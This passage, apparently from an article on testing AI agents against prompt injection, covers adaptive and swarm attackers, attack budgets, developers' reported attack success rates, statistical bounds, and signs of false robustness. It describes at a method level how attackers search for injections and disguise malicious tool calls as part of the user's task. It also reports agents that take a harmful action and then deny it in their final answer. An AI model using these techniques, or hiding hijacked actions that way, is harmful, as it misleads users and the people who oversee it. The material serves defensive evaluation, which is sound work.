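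Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open, and *AutoDojo* sorts tasks on this basis. GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard had an ASR of 17.3% when the request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the agent had to do whatever a document said. The second figure covers only 24 cases, but several other defences show the same pattern. A test with only precise requests would miss this weakness.

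The third step is to run a fresh automated attacker against the frozen agent, as is done after co-training. One type of attacker isn't enough, because it can miss attacks that another would find. Given the same number of agent runs, AutoDojo's search hijacked the PIGuard agent in 28.0% of cases, while the best of four earlier adaptive attacks hijacked it in 18.1%.

The developer should test the agent both with an attacker that knows how the defence works and with one that doesn't, and report the higher attack success rate (ASR), because this knowledge can raise or lower it. AutoDojo's ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when its attacker could see why each injection had failed and how the PIGuard detector had scored it. The attacker began writing injections that passed the detector but no longer persuaded the agent. In the MELON experiment, extra knowledge raised the ASR.

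Human red teamers test the agent next, because their time is expensive and the automated attacker will already have found the easy failures. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving them the details of every defence in the system. The developer should record how many people took part, how long they worked and how many injections they submitted, since a week of work by experts is a harder test than an afternoon by volunteers.

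Finally, the developer should run the successful injections again on new rollouts, because a long search also selects for luck. Suppose an agent obeys any injection, good or bad, once in 1,000 attempts. With 800 attempts per scenario, the attacker will still record a hijack in

$$1-0.999^{800}\approx 55\%$$

of the scenarios. If the developer runs each winning injection another 100 times, almost none of them will work again. An injection that works 40 times out of 100 is far more dangerous, so the results should include the re-test rates as well as the share of scenarios broken. Trying the winning injections with other user requests shows whether the attacker would need to know what the user is going to ask.

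If the agent fails, it makes sense for the developer to train on the successful attacks. Those attacks then belong to the training set, so the next version needs a new test attacker.

### Budget and attacker strength

AutoDojo also measured how much a longer search helps the attacker. The attacker can't see the defence and learns only how often an injection succeeds. It has to find one injection that works for all the user requests that lead the agent to the same content. At each iteration, a language model writes a new injection based on the best ones so far. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard on 389 AgentDojo cases.

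| Attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| Static | 0.0% |
| AutoDojo, 2 iterations | 26.0% |
| AutoDojo, 6 iterations | 28.0% |
| AutoDojo, 12 iterations | 30.8% |

Most of the gain in attack success came in the first two iterations, partly because the search starts from injections that earlier attacks had produced. Success on the banking and Slack tasks levelled off by the sixth iteration, while success on the travel tasks rose most between the sixth and the twelfth. The overall curve can therefore look nearly flat while the attacker is still improving on some tasks. A flat curve can also reflect the limits of this particular attacker.

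In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results for a much stronger attacker, a swarm of cooperating agents. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the target agent carry out a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to get the agent to log a blood pressure reading. Because the request is harmless, an agent that ignores it is probably distinguishing its user's instructions from text in a tool output, whereas an agent that refuses to send money to a stranger may only be recognizing fraud. An attack counts as successful only if the target agent's next action calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

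The swarm had eight teams of two agents, and each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320. The agents started with a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. They couldn't see the defender's reasoning, and the researchers turned off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt.

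| Defender | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Even against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, attacks succeeded 13% of the time at 150 queries and 34% at the full budget of roughly twice as many, with no sign of levelling off. With 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for the 34% figure is about 25% to 44%.

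The choice of attacker mattered as much as the budget. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it didn't succeed in any scenario in 150 queries, so a developer who had used only that attacker would have reported perfect resistance. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon, when used as the attacker, was better at abandoning weak strategies and making the malicious tool call look like a necessary part of the user's task. As attacking models improve, an old test result becomes less reliable even if the agent hasn't changed.

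A determined attacker might do better still, because the list of strategies stayed fixed in most of the tests. When the swarm started with an empty list and added each new success to it, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to Gemini 4 Argon was 5%, compared with 35% when the list stayed empty. The researchers report this comparison only for Gemini 3.8 Flash as the defender, so the 66% figure for Gemini 4 Argon may be too optimistic.

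The scenarios use harmless goals and leave out the outer protections, so the results don't show that a third of real attacks on Gemini 4 Argon would succeed. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of the swarm with Google's protections turned on, using GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, where the goals are mostly harmful. It succeeded in six of the 80 within 25 queries. This test also used a weaker attacker and a much smaller budget, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the protections.

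### Figures from developers' own tests

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with results reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). According to TechFeed, the benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Gray Swan also ran the public attack competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes.

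OpenAI's main figures come from GPT-Red, the attacker it trained. The GPT-6 Astra card reports the defender's average success, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the corresponding attack figures for GPT-5.6, whose most capable version is called Sol. The table converts all these figures to attack success rate (ASR).

| Model | Attacks | Attempts | ASR |
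|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% |

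The Gray Swan benchmark rows come from one test, so they can be used to compare models, although Anthropic ran the test and helped develop the benchmark. The GPT-Red rows show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test attacker is closely related to the training attacker. For part of its jailbreak testing, OpenAI used an attacker it had kept out of training, which is better evidence that resistance carries over to new attacks.

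Claude Opus 5's 0.2% and GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% are not comparable, because the attacks, scenarios and goals differ. OpenAI also averages over queries to the defender, so if GPT-Red broke a scenario on its fiftieth query, the first 49 would count as failed attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both tests, with an ASR of 3.77% in one and 20.0% in the other, and neither number can be calculated from the other.

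Repeated attempts also help attackers here. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, as in CAISI's tests. For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation turns 0.21% per query into 19% over 100 queries, but the true figure could be far lower for the same reason.

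The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With additional safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. Publishing only the coding result would give a misleading picture of the model.

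Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which says that attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Their own swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios. The attack goals also differed between the two tests, so the attacker isn't the only reason for the gap, but a success rate below 1% for old attacks doesn't show that the model can resist new ones.

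### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the developer runs 300 independent trials and the agent resists every one. If the true ASR is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

For any large number of trials $n$ without a success, the bound is close to $3/n$. A test with no successes in 300 trials is therefore compatible with an attack that works 1% of the time. An attacker who tries such an attack 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

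$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

To show that the ASR over 100 attempts is below 5%, the developer would need to bound the per-attempt ASR at about 0.05%, which takes about 5,840 trials without a successful attack. Alternatively, the developer can test 59 independent scenarios with 100 attempts each. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within 100 attempts is also about 5%. This takes 5,900 trials but doesn't assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

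The trials need to be independent. If the 300 trials consist of ten injections with 30 rollouts each, the developer has a good estimate of how often those ten succeed but little information about other injections. With only ten independent injections and no successes, up to 26% of injections from the same source could be effective. Testing 300 different injections once each gives much better coverage, but less information about any single injection.

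Even the best version of this test covers only the attacks that the test attacker tends to write. Suppose that one in 1,000 of its injections hijacks the agent every time and the rest never work. The average ASR is then 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that 300 random injections include none of the dangerous ones. The 1% bound on the average ASR is correct, but an attacker who finds a dangerous injection will succeed every time they use it.

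The calculation does not cover injections that the test attacker would never write. If the attacker only writes false recipe corrections, another 10,000 trials would tighten the bound on false corrections but provide no evidence about false notices from the shopping-list service.

In the swarm study, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the share that this attacker would break in 150 queries. With the same number of queries, a stronger attacker broke 13%. The 3% bound was statistically correct, but it applied only to the first attacker, and the developer's real opponents may be better.

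The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's system card, that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. This is an excellent result, but the same caution applies, and it can't show that the problem is solved. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, and that bound covers only attackers like the one in the test.

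### Signs of false robustness

A low static ASR and a high adaptive ASR usually mean the agent has learned to recognize familiar attacks. Meta-SecAlign, with a static ASR of 5% and an adaptive ASR of 96%, is typical. If both are low, the developer still has to check that the adaptive attacker is competent. Kurakin and colleagues tried an open-source attack from a toolkit called Prompt Siren on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it succeeded in only two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Giving it more turns didn't seem to help. A developer who relied on this attack could wrongly conclude that the agent was robust. Running the same attack against the original agent for comparison would reveal the mistake.

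A judge that misses successful attacks produces the same false reassurance. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their final answer. A judge that reads only the answer would count these episodes as resisted attacks. DTap's judges avoid this by checking the environment. Running more trials doesn't correct this error, because a judge that can't recognize a certain hijack will miss it every time. People should therefore review a sample of episodes here too, including some marked as safe for each attack family. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges had to decide appeals.

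The ASR can also fall because the agent completes fewer legitimate tasks. In AutoDojo's tests, PIGuard cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's ASR against static attacks to zero, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adapted attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The developer should therefore measure utility with the same filters, prompts and settings that the attackers faced. Otherwise, the developer could report the utility of a permissive configuration alongside the ASR of a strict one, a combination no user would get.
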